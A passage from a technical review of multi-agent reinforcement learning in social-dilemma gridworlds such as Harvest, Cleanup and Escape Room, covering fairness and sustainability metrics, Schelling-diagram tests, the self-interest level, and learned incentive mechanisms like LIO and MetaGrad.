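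Partly for this reason, Gallego also reports the return of the worst-off agent, $\min_i R_i$. Economists call the goal of raising this minimum "maximin" and associate it with the philosopher John Rawls. The measure stays meaningful when returns are negative, and a group cannot improve it just by lowering the returns of better-off agents.

### The best possible score in Escape Room

In Escape Room, the choice of accounting changes the best possible score. With $n$ agents, $m$ of whom must pull the lever, the best outcome is for $m$ agents to pull and lose 1 each while the other $n - m$ leave together and get 10 each. The total environment reward is $10(n-m) - m$. A designer has to pay each puller slightly more than 1, written $1+\varepsilon$, to make pulling worthwhile. After subtracting these payments, the optimum is

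$$10(n-m) - m - m(1+\varepsilon).$$

| What the total counts | ER(5, 2) | ER(10, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment rewards plus incentives received | just over 30 | just over 50 |
| Environment rewards only | 28 | 45 |
| Environment rewards minus the designer's payments | just under 26 | just under 40 |

Yang and colleagues give the optimum in their 2021 paper as about 26 for the smaller game and 40 for the larger one. Guresti and colleagues give 28 and 45 for the same games because they leave out the cost of incentives, and they wrongly attribute the figure of 45 to Yang and colleagues. The figures of 26 and 28 describe the same behaviour, though a reader comparing the two papers' graphs might conclude that the later method earns more.

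Both figures are defensible. If the designer is part of the group, like a club that pays members from a shared fund, the payments only transfer money within the group, which is 28 better off. If the designer is an outsider with a budget, the net benefit of its spending is 26. When agents pay each other, the total is the same whether or not payments are counted. In ER(2, 1), a puller that receives 1.1 finishes with 0.1 and the agent that leaves finishes with 8.9, for a total of 9, the same as without the payment.

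Counting the cost of incentives matters most when a scheme pays more than it needs to. In ER(10, 5), a designer that pays each puller the maximum of 2 has a net score of 35, compared with about 40 for a less wasteful scheme. Both produce an environment reward of 45, so they look equally good if only environment rewards are counted.

Yang and colleagues' designer learns only from the rewards of the next episode, so subtracting the cost of incentives from the current episode's reward would not affect what it learns. They therefore put the cost in a separate penalty during training and subtract it from the designer's reward only during testing.

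### Sustainability and peace

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward. A group that eats at an even pace through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and one that strips the orchard early scores much less. In Wu's baseline for Harvest, where agents have no information about each other's reputations, sustainability falls from about 480 to 260 as they learn to harvest faster.

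The sustainability measure does not depend on how much the agents eat. A group that eats ten apples around step 900 scores about 900, far higher than a group that eats a thousand apples evenly over the episode. In a less extreme case from Wu's results, when agents relied only on their own observations of each other, separate training runs ended with similar numbers of apples but very different sustainability.

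Sustainability, the average time at which agents collect rewards, suits Harvest better than Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples cannot grow until an agent cleans the river, so a group that does nothing for the first half of the episode scores higher than one that starts cleaning immediately. The metric is also undefined for an agent that only cleans, because it never eats an apple. Counting incentives as rewards gives that agent a score, but the score then depends on when the incentives arrive.

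In their version of Harvest, Guo and colleagues use a simpler measure called orchard lifetime, which is the step at which the agents eat the last apple. It rises when agents leave enough apples for the orchard to regrow, but a single overlooked apple can also raise it. If five agents each eat 12 apples in the first 20 steps and one of them finds a last apple at step 300, the orchard lifetime is 300, but sustainability is only about 15.

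Peace is the average number of agents in play:

$$P = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_i^t,$$

where $I_i^t$ is 1 if agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ because another agent has tagged it, and 0 otherwise. In Perolat and colleagues' game, a hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so each hit in a 1,000-step episode lowers peace by 0.025. The highest possible score is $N$, when nobody is ever hit. Missed shots have no effect.

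Fines don't affect the measure either, because they remove nobody from the game. Hughes and colleagues leave it out and use the letter $P$ for the amount of waste cleaned, which can cause confusion when comparing the papers.

The peace metric also does not distinguish an agent that punishes overharvesting from one that shoots a rival to take its apples. Wu adds punishment accuracy, the share of hits whose target has a negative reputation. Agents lose reputation under fixed rules, for example when another agent sees them eat one of the last two apples in view. The measure's quality depends on those rules, but it does separate punishment from indiscriminate shooting.

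### How Harvest recovered without restraint

The training runs of Perolat and colleagues show why peace belongs next to return. Their agents passed through three phases.

1. For about the first 900 training episodes, the agents moved almost at random and then gradually learned to find apples. The orchard stayed healthy, and collective return was close to the highest level it would ever reach. The agents also learned to stop tagging each other, since they gained nothing from it, so peace rose.
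2. The agents then became too good at harvesting. They emptied the orchard by about step 500 of each episode, and both return and sustainability collapsed. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.
3. From about episode 1,500, return and sustainability recovered, and eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

The agents had learned to shoot each other, though a graph of return alone would suggest that they had learned restraint. When apples were scarce, an agent could gain by removing a rival, and the agents gradually began to do this when apples were plentiful too. Each hit left one fewer agent eating for 25 steps, which gave the orchard time to regrow. The peace metric fell steadily throughout the recovery in return. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam used for shooting, the agents' policies were much less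 sustainable.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It kept the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, collecting more apples than they did. Inequality was also higher on maps whose walls made it easier to keep others out. The orchard can therefore survive because one agent has made part of it private, even if no agent has learned to share.

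A mechanism that raised return in Harvest by encouraging agents to tag each other would look successful if researchers measured only return and sustainability, and not peace. Wu's reputation system more than doubled return compared with the baseline and also raised peace. The version that shared every agent's opinions with the whole group had the highest return but lower equality than the baseline. Wu suggests this was because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everybody and had little chance to recover.

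### Who does the cleaning

In Cleanup, the most direct measure of cooperation is the amount of waste each agent clears. Hughes and colleagues report the total, $\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the number of cells that agent $i$ cleans. Firing the cleaning beam at clean water does not count. The total measures how much of the public good the group provides, but not how many agents provide it.

Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the effective number of cleaners,

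$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all the cleaning. If one agent does everything, the result is 1. If five agents do equal amounts, it is 5.

| Cells cleared by each of five agents | Total | Effective number of cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 |

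In the last row, the agents share the cleaning equally but do almost none, so this number should be reported with total cleaning. A low number can reflect sensible specialisation, since an agent that stays at the river wastes no time walking. Guo and colleagues look at whether total cleaning stays high as the number of cleaners falls. The agents have divided the labour if cleaning and returns both stay high, but more of them are free-riding if both fall.

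A count of cleared cells can miss some of the cleaning. In Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup, the darkest waste needs three successive treatments before it turns into water. If only the third treatment counts as clearing the cell, an agent that specialises in the first two gets no credit.

Collective return can be excellent while one or two agents carry the whole burden. Gallego's experiments in Cleanup have a language model write one program that controls all ten agents, while a second model revises the instructions and tools that the first one works with. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the program, the results depended on the goal that Gallego gave the second model:

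| Goal | Collective return per step | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest collective return | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Highest return for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

The first kind of program tended to make the same agents clean all the time, and the second made them take turns. The difference in collective return is about 1%, so a study that reported only return would treat the two programs as nearly interchangeable. For the agent stuck at the river, the difference is 501. (Since one program controls everybody, no agent here has a chance to refuse. Selfish agents might well abandon the first arrangement.)

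### Combining the measures into one score

An incentive designer needs a single number to maximise, so researchers sometimes combine several measures. In Gather-Trade-Build, the simulated economy in Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper, agents collect resources, trade them and build houses for money. A designer sets their taxes and shares the revenue equally among them, aiming to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, summed over the episode.

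In one training run, the designer quickly raised this score by taxing the most skilled agents heavily. After about 1,300 episodes, incomes after redistribution were almost equal and the combined score had reached an early peak. The taxes equalised incomes immediately, but they also gave the agents less reason to earn. Over thousands of episodes the agents learned to work less, and productivity fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900. The designer later changed the taxes, and productivity recovered with little change in equality.

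Anyone who had stopped the run at the early peak would have chosen a tax policy that soon ruined the economy. Plotting productivity and equality separately reveals the problem, as does waiting until the agents have finished adapting.

### What papers on incentives report

Papers on learned incentives mostly report collective return and the incentives themselves. Yang and colleagues (2020) plot the total environment reward in Escape Room and Cleanup, and the incentives that agents in each role receive. Guresti and colleagues do the same for a central designer. Neither paper reports equality, sustainability or peace. Yang and colleagues (2021) measure equality in the simulated economy but not in Cleanup.

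Some of these omissions are harmless. Yang and colleagues removed the tagging beam from Cleanup, so the peace metric would always equal 2, the number of agents. The sustainability metric would add little in a 50-step game, where late rewards may just mean that the agents started slowly.

Leaving out equality is more serious. In the 2020 experiments, one agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples. In the runs that came close to the best possible collective return, equality must have been close to 0.5, the minimum for two agents, if only apples are counted. Counting the payments to the cleaner would raise equality by an amount that depends on their size and on whether they come out of the harvester's return.

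The plots of incentives provide some of the missing information. Guresti and colleagues use them to show that the earlier central designer also paid the harvester, which already had good reason to eat apples. That payment would not appear in the total environment reward. To let readers calculate return and equality under any of the accounting rules above, a paper would need to report each agent's environment reward, the incentives it received and the incentives it paid, as well as the total spending of the designer, if there is one.

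## Tests of whether the environments are social dilemmas

A rise in collective return is evidence for an incentive only if the agents faced a dilemma without it. Selfish agents may already keep an orchard alive, in which case there is no dilemma to resolve. They may also do badly because they never learned how the game works, and better training might then help as much as an incentive.

A gridworld has no payoff table to check for a social dilemma. Researchers instead obtain some policies that cooperate and some that defect, which is the hard part, then mix them in every proportion and plot the average rewards as a Schelling diagram.

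### Changing the world to force a choice

Hughes and colleagues altered their games to force some agents to cooperate or free-ride. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperators by preventing them from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-riders by removing their ability to clean, and encouraged the rest to clean by adding a small group reward. The agents then learned as usual, and the diagrams for both games met the conditions for a sequential social dilemma.

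The incentive to defect in Cleanup is greed, meaning that an agent whose four partners all cooperate earns more by free-riding. Each of the five players still earns more when all cooperate than when all defect or when it cooperates alone. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes the diagram this way and reports the same pattern in people. Jaques and colleagues note that in both games even exploited cooperators earn more than agents in a group where everybody defects. If that includes a lone cooperator, agents have no reason to defect out of fear that others will defect, and the games resemble Chicken, in which an agent gains by cooperating when everyone else defects but not when everyone else cooperates.

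Part of the Cleanup result follows from the set-up. Episodes start with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so five agents that cannot clean earn nothing, or a negative return if they fine each other. Mutual cooperation therefore beats mutual defection as long as cooperators earn a positive return. Selfish agents that can clean might do some of it when the apples run out, so the diagram probably exaggerates the harm from selfishness. The finding of greed doesn't have this problem, because both payoffs in that comparison come from groups in which some agents clean.

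Another method rewards agents for behaving in a certain way, without changing their abilities. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) did this in a rowing game, adding 5 to an agent's reward for each stroke of its assigned type and subtracting 5 for each stroke of the other type. It then confirmed that the agents nearly always rowed as assigned. With language models, a prompt can assign the role. Guo and colleagues used such prompts and found that both of their games qualify as dilemmas.

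### How the choice of policies changes the diagram

Even if the diagram for one pair of cooperating and defecting policies meets the conditions, the diagram for another pair in the same game may not.

Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams for their version of Harvest by dividing agents in four ways: fast or slow, patient or impatient, with a large or small neural network, and with or without the ability to tag others. They also redrew the tagging diagram during training. After 500 episodes, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, if more than five agents were already refraining, another switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. By then an agent got a higher return by tagging, whatever the others did, although collective return was highest with seven non-taggers. An incentive based on the early diagram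 would have been wrong for the later agents.

### The nine games in SocialJax

*SocialJax* takes its cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward and its defectors from groups trained on individual rewards, then averages their returns over 30 episodes. All nine games are social dilemmas by this test, but the temptations to defect often differ from those the games' rules suggest. *SocialJax* also matches each game to a classic dilemma, so these matches can be compared with the test results.

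| Game | Classic counterpart | Temptation in the classic game | Temptation in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Prisoner's dilemma | Greed and fear | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Prisoner's dilemma | Greed and fear | Mainly greed |
| Mushrooms | Chicken | Greed | Fear |
| Coop Mining | Stag Hunt | Fear | Mainly greed |
| Gift Refinement | Stag Hunt | Fear | Fear |
| Clean Up | Tragedy of the commons | – | Greed |
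| Commons Harvest (three maps) | Tragedy of the commons | – | Fear |

Only Gift Refinement matches its counterpart exactly, while Mushrooms and Coop Mining have the opposite temptation. In the diagram for Coins, an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator, even though taking the partner's coins is rewarded and greed ought to appear. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, found both greed and fear in their own version of Coins. The results may disagree because coins appear differently in the two versions. The policies may also differ in skill as well as selfishness, since a defector that plays badly makes defection look unrewarding.

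This version of Clean Up is a social dilemma only for some numbers of cooperating agents. Apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, so an agent with no cooperating partners, or just one, earns almost nothing whatever it does. With two cooperating partners, it gains by becoming the third. With three or more, it earns more by defecting. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the number of cooperators needed the minimum viable coalition size, and notes that larger coalitions generally require more coordination. A designer that rewarded only one agent for cleaning would see no benefit and might wrongly conclude that the bonus was too small.

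In the open map of Commons Harvest, a single defector badly hurts everyone else by taking the last apple from patch after patch. In the closed map, doing the same harm takes more than one defector, because a defector that has emptied one room must find the entrance to the other.

### The self-interest level

Fear and greed describe the kind of temptation, but a mechanism designer also needs to know how strongly agents must care about each other to overcome it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure this by extending their earlier work on reward sharing to gridworlds. Each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

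$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

Agents are fully selfish at $s = 1$, while at $s = 1/n$ each receives the group's average reward, so their interests coincide. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains everyone's best choice, so they must exchange at least $1 - s^*$.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 becomes:

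| Your payoff after sharing | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 4(1 − s) |
| You defect | 4s | 1 |

If each player keeps 80% of its reward, defecting still gives a higher payoff than cooperating, 3.2 versus 3 against a cooperator and 1 versus 0.8 against a defector. At 70%, cooperating gives the higher payoff, 3 versus 2.8 against a cooperator and 1.2 versus 1 against a defector. The better choice changes at $s = 3/4$ against either opponent, which is the limit given earlier.

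If defecting still earns you 1 but cooperating gives the other player $b$ instead of 3, the same calculation gives $s^* = b/(b+1)$.

| What cooperating gives the other player | Gap between the lines of the Schelling diagram | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 |

A bonus of just over 1 for cooperating would solve all three games, since the gap is the same. The last game needs much less reward sharing, because a small sacrifice there helps the other player a lot. The self-interest level $s^*$ also doesn't depend on the units of reward. Doubling every payoff doubles the gap and the necessary bonus but leaves $s^*$ unchanged, so a designer can use $s^*$ to compare games with different scoring.

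The numbers in a Schelling diagram are enough to calculate $s^*$ for two fixed policies. Training agents in a gridworld under different amounts of sharing adds information, because the agents can find policies between the diagram's cooperators and defectors. Even with enough sharing to make full cooperation better than full defection, agents may still be better off doing slightly less than their part.

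### Estimating the level by training

Willis and colleagues estimate the level in three steps:

1. Train one agent alone, then add players one at a time until the game is full. All of them are selfish.
2. Introduce sharing, and keep training as $s$ falls. At first each agent values its own reward 20 times as much as another agent's, and at the end it values them equally.
3. Find the value of $s$ with the highest collective return, then choose the largest $s$ whose return is not statistically worse.

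The researchers start from selfish policies on purpose. If sharing pulls agents out of established selfish habits, it probably leads to cooperation from other starting points too. They repeated the procedure five times for each game, with 9,000 episodes at every stage, and obtained these average collective returns with seven agents:

| Fraction kept | Weight on own reward : another agent's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
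|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 : 1 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 5 : 2 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 : 1 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 5 : 3 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimate is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, so agents must exchange roughly 70% to 75% of their rewards. Each of the six partners receives only a sixth of what an agent gives away, so the agent still weights its own reward more heavily than any one partner's. An agent that weights its own reward twice as heavily as each partner's will give up an apple if the others gain more than two apples between them. The least rewarding act of cooperation therefore seems to bring the others 2 to 2.5 apples in Clean Up, and 2.5 to 3 in Commons Harvest, for each apple the agent gives up.

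The difference between the two games' estimates depends on the p-value cut-off. Willis and colleagues reject a value of $s$ if its p-value (roughly, the probability that chance alone would produce a shortfall at least this large) is below 0.1. In Clean Up, they rejected 0.29, which had a p-value of 0.06. Under the more common cut-off of 0.05, they would have kept it, and both games would have had the same estimate.

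Sharing also changed who cleaned in Clean Up. Before sharing, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time, collected no apples, and was rewarded through its share of the others' apples.

### Externality Mushrooms

The procedure gave a different result in Externality Mushrooms, the five-player Melting Pot game on which *SocialJax* based its Mushrooms. Sharing slightly lowered collective return because, as a Schelling diagram showed, the group did best with one defector and agents were generally better off cooperating anyway. The game is not a social dilemma under Willis and colleagues' strict definition, which requires every act of cooperation to raise collective return.

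In the mushroom environment, eating green mushrooms is the better choice even for a selfish agent, although the rules make the environment look like a social dilemma. An agent gets a reward of 1 from eating a red mushroom and only 0.4, its share of a reward of 2, from eating a green one. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms benefits later when its partners eat the new ones.

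Agents that trained with all five players from the start never discovered this, and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Agents that began alone did discover it, because a green mushroom is worth the full 2 to a single player, and they kept eating green mushrooms as others joined. So the first group had a learning problem, not a conflict of interest. An incentive to eat green mushrooms could have raised their return a great deal, and a researcher might have credited it with solving a social dilemma, even though an agent capable of working out the growth rule would not have needed it.

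This casts some doubt on the *SocialJax* result for Mushrooms, where sharing did raise collective return, from 232 to 415, and the diagram showed fear. This version may be a real dilemma, because its rules are different (for instance, orange mushrooms penalise every agent instead of destroying red ones). But its defectors were trained on individual rewards, and that kind of training led Willis and colleagues' agents to a bad policy that wasn't even in their own interest.

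*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines a dilemma, without labeling policies, as a game whose price of anarchy is above 1. This means that the best possible total reward exceeds the total at some equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The definition avoids arguments about what cooperation is, but applying it requires finding the equilibria. The agents eating red mushrooms had stopped improving and appeared to have reached one, although each could have gained by switching.

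### Why a check on one version does not cover another

Whether an environment is a social dilemma can depend on the number of agents. As Willis and colleagues added selfish agents to Commons Harvest, groups of two, three and four kept the orchard alive in all five runs. With five or more, the agents ate all the apples and returns collapsed. An agent in a small group bears more of the loss from its own overharvesting, and that was enough to restrain it. An incentive tested on three agents in this game would have had little overharvesting to prevent.

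Whether an environment is a social dilemma can also depend on the size of its map. Perolat and colleagues built one map so small that a single agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple, and a larger one that a lone agent could not exhaust but several agents easily could. Growth rates can also affect whether restraint is useful. Under Dong and colleagues' rules for Harvest, a small patch grows faster with one apple left than with three, so restrained policies from another version might waste apples.

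*SocialJax* also trains agents with shared rewards, so it provides a partial check on the self-interest levels. In Clean Up, the best of its five settings lets each of seven agents keep 0.25 of its own reward, which matches Willis and colleagues' best value. The results disagree for the open map of Commons Harvest. Agents that kept 0.25 collected 283, compared with 420 when they shared equally, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents had already reached their best return at 0.29. The map layouts and training procedures differ, and either could explain the disagreement.

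In Coins, we can calculate how much sharing it takes to make leaving the partner's coin worthwhile. Suppose each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward and gives the rest to its partner. Taking the partner's coin gives the taker 1 and takes 2 from the partner, so after sharing it is worth $s - 2(1-s) = 3s - 2$ to the taker. If the partner collects the coin instead, the other agent receives $1 - s$, so leaving the coin is better when $s$ is below 3/4. The trained agents in *SocialJax* behaved as this predicts. Pairs that kept 0.8 of their reward collected 93 in total, while pairs that kept two thirds collected 162, almost as much as the 164 from equal sharing.

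An estimate of $s^*$ also depends on the agents' history. Willis and colleagues trained new agents that had learned to play alone but had never played with a partner. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, though more slowly. Agents may therefore need to share less to avoid developing selfish habits than to unlearn them.

Finally, the method measures success against the best return that the trained agents reach, which may be far from the best possible. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone collected more than seven agents that shared everything, so all seven would have been better off if six of them had stayed out of the way. Better learners might reach a higher collective return, but nobody knows whether 0.29 would be enough for them to do so.

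### The two-agent games in incentive papers

Yang and colleagues tested their incentive mechanisms on two-agent maps of Cleanup, and none of the diagrams described above covers those maps. The closest is Kong and colleagues' diagram for a four-agent Cleanup on an 8×8 map. Apples on that map grow with a probability of at most 0.4 and stop growing at 50% waste. Both values are halfway between those for Yang and colleagues' two maps. Kong and colleagues found greed, meaning that an agent with three cooperating partners did better by defecting. But their agents remove waste by walking onto it instead of using a cleaning beam, and each agent's cleaning benefits three others instead of one.

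With only two agents, a selfish agent whose partner never cleans can still clean the river itself and then eat. This suggests greed without fear, as in Chicken, so the incentive would mainly have to determine which agent cleans and keep that agent at the river. Checking this would take little work, since a two-player diagram has only four points.

We can check whether Escape Room is a social dilemma without training agents, but the answer depends on how cooperation is defined. If a defector in ER(2, 1) is an agent that always goes to the door, a cooperator could be one that always goes to the lever, or one that goes to the lever only when the other agent doesn't.

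| Average return per agent | Always pulls the lever | Pulls only if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 4.5 |
| Lone cooperator | −1 | −1 |
| Lone defector | 10 | 10 |
| Both defect | −1 | −1 |

If cooperating means always pulling the lever, mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection because neither agent leaves, so the game is not a sequential social dilemma. If it means pulling only when needed, one agent pulls and the other leaves, for an average reward of 4.5, and the game qualifies because of greed. An incentive that rewarded both agents for pulling every time would produce perfect cooperation under the first definition, but neither agent would get out of the room.

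## Training experiments with learned incentives

A useful incentive has to divide the work among agents as well as reward it. In Escape Room, which agent should pull the lever is not specified in advance, so the incentive function has to be learned from how the agents' behaviour changes while they are still learning themselves. Researchers first tried this with agents that reward each other, then with a central designer, and later with a designer that has no access to how the agents learn.

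### How LIO learns what to reward

Yang and colleagues named the reward-giving agents in their 2020 paper LIO, for Learning to Incentivize Others. LIO's incentive function is a small neural network, and each reward it gives lies between 0 and a fixed maximum (2 in Escape Room and Cleanup). Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and hand out incentives as they go.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, using its environment reward plus the incentives it received.
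3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function according to its own environment reward in the new episode.

To make the adjustment, the giver needs to know how recipients learn. In step 2, recipient $j$ changes its policy parameters from $\theta^j$ to

$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \alpha\sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi^j(a_t^j\mid o_t^j)\,G_t^j,$$

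where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\pi^j(a_t^j\mid o_t^j)$ is the probability of the action that $j$ took given what it saw, and $G_t^j$ is the discounted sum of its rewards from step $t$ onwards. The update makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. Since $G_t^j$ includes the incentives, the giver can calculate how a slightly different incentive would have changed $j$'s new policy. The gradient for giver $i$, whose incentive function has parameters $\eta^i$, is

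$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i.$$

$J^i$ is the giver's expected environment return in the new episode. The term $\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j$ measures how the incentive changes the recipient's policy, and $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i$ measures how the recipient's policy changes the giver's return.

Suppose agent A pulls the lever in ER(2, 1), and agent B, at the door, gives it an incentive of 0.3. A still loses 0.7 overall, so its update makes pulling less likely, but by less than it would have without the incentive. B can calculate that a larger incentive would have left A more likely to pull. B has received 10 when A pulled and lost 1 when A didn't, so it raises the incentive. This process can start only if A sometimes pulls the lever by chance, so Yang and colleagues make every agent act at random in a small share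 of its moves throughout training.

The giver also subtracts a penalty from its objective for the rewards it hands out, and this penalty needs careful tuning. The penalty applies immediately, but the benefit of an incentive appears only once the recipient has learned from it. If the penalty is too large, the incentives shrink to zero before they have any effect. With no penalty, agents may hand out rewards that serve no purpose.

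### The proof for the prisoner's dilemma

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Defecting therefore raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2.

Let agent 1 give agent 2 an incentive of $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting, and let $\theta$ be the probability that agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2's update is

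$$\hat\theta = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,(\eta_C-\eta_D-1),$$

so it cooperates more only if the incentive for cooperating exceeds the one for defecting by more than the 1 it gains by defecting. Agent 1 differentiates through this update and gets

$$\eta_C \leftarrow \eta_C + 2k,\qquad \eta_D \leftarrow \eta_D - 2k,\qquad k=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate of the incentive function. The 2 is the value to agent 1 of agent 2's cooperation, which is the same whether agent 1 cooperates (−1 instead of −3) or defects (0 instead of −2). The difference $\eta_C-\eta_D$ therefore grows in every round until it passes 1, and from then on $\theta$ rises. The same argument with the agents swapped completes the proof.

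Agent 2's probability of cooperating falls before it rises. Suppose it starts at 0.5, $\eta_C-\eta_D$ starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 per round, and $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ is 0.005. The probability falls to about 0.25 over the first 100 rounds, returns to 0.5 around round 200, and reaches 1 after about 270 rounds. If the incentive grew half as fast, agent 2 would stop cooperating altogether around round 200, just as the incentive became large enough to favor cooperation. Under the formulas, the probability would still rise again, but an agent that learns from experience would no longer cooperate and receive the incentive unless something forced it to explore.

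The proof uses exact gradients and leaves out the penalty for giving. Leaving it out is harmless in this game because agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1, and an incentive just over 1 is enough to obtain it.

In 20 training runs with estimated gradients, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2. Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that cannot give incentives, and the joint reward settled near −3. The LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. With an incentive of 1.1, the partner would receive −1.9, barely better than the −2 it would get from mutual defection, while the LIO agent would keep nearly all of the gain. Two LIO agents cooperate because each rewards the other, but the same learning rule produces a kind of exploitation when only one agent can give incentives.

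### LIO in Escape Room and Cleanup

Across 20 runs, LIO groups came close to the maximum total reward in Escape Room, which is 9 in ER(2, 1) and 8 in ER(3, 2). They also reached the optimum in ER(5, 3), where three agents pull the lever and two leave through the door. Agents that ended up at the lever had received incentives for pulling it and almost none for other actions, while those that ended up at the door received almost no incentives at all.

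Ordinary reinforcement learners without incentives finished with a negative total reward because they either stayed at the start or went to a closed door. Yang and colleagues then gave ordinary learners an extra action that rewards another agent. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run. Results also varied widely for LOLA, an earlier method whose agents anticipate each other's learning but influence it only through their actions. In the asymmetric Escape Room, where one particular agent has to pull the lever, LOLA succeeded in two of 20 runs.

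The extra episode in step 3 also helps. When Yang and colleagues used a single episode to update both the recipients and the giver, the giver earned less, its results varied more, and it gave out more reward than necessary.

In Cleanup, with two agents and five runs on each map, LIO achieved nearly the same return as a single learner that optimises both agents' joint reward. One agent cleaned the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner incentives. Selfish agents without LIO learned to clean, but then both rushed to the apples. Agents with the inequity aversion proposed by Hughes and colleagues behaved in much the same way.

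Yang and colleagues also checked what the harvester's incentive function had learned to reward. They paired the harvester with three scripted agents: one that cleaned waste, one that fired its cleaning beam but missed, and one that walked around in the river. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes of training, the harvester rewarded cleaning clearly more than missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding misses. Its training partner had stopped missing by then, so training no longer included examples of what not to reward, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the function had lost the distinction.

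The mistake did no harm in training, because the partner kept cleaning. But an agent that discovered the mistake could fire at clean water and still collect the reward. A high return therefore shows that the incentive works on the agent it was trained with, but not that it rewards the right behavior. Yang and colleagues propose keeping more random exploration, as in Escape Room, where agents made at least 10% or 30% of their moves at random, depending on the version. In Cleanup, the minimum was 5%. More exploration would keep giving the function examples of misses, but it would also make the agents waste more moves.

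### From agents to a central designer

LIO works only if someone deploys LIO agents. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang et al., 2022) moves the incentive function to a central designer, called MetaGrad, and leaves the agents as ordinary selfish learners. The four steps are the same, except that step 4 maximises the return of the whole group. Each new episode also serves as the first episode of the next round, so the designer needs no extra episodes.

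MetaGrad assigns an incentive to each type of action rather than to each agent. In Escape Room, the network has three outputs, one for each place an agent can choose, whether there are two agents or ten. In Cleanup, the types are firing the cleaning beam, collecting an apple, and everything else.

Over eight runs, MetaGrad reached the optimum in ER(5, 2) and ER(10, 5), which is about 26 and 40 respectively after subtracting the incentives. In ER(2, 1), the agent at the lever received incentives of slightly more than 1 in most episodes, and incentives for the agent at the door fell to zero. In ten runs of two-agent Cleanup on the 7×7 map, MetaGrad came close to the return of a single policy controlling both agents. However, the two Cleanup agents shared one set of network parameters, which agents with separate owners would not do.

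### Why ordinary reinforcement learning fails in Escape Room

An alternative is to treat the designer as another reinforcement learner, whose actions are incentives and whose reward is the group's return minus the incentives it gives out. Yang and colleagues call this method dual-RL, and it did not solve Escape Room.

The designer had very few schemes to choose from. In one version there were eight, because it only had to decide which of the three actions should earn an incentive of 1.1. But the benefit of an incentive comes too late for ordinary reinforcement learning. If the designer rewards lever-pulling in episode 50, its own reward falls by 1.1 for every pull in that episode, and the credit for the later improvement goes to whatever the designer is doing by then. The designer learns the right scheme only if it happens to be using the same incentive again when the benefit arrives.

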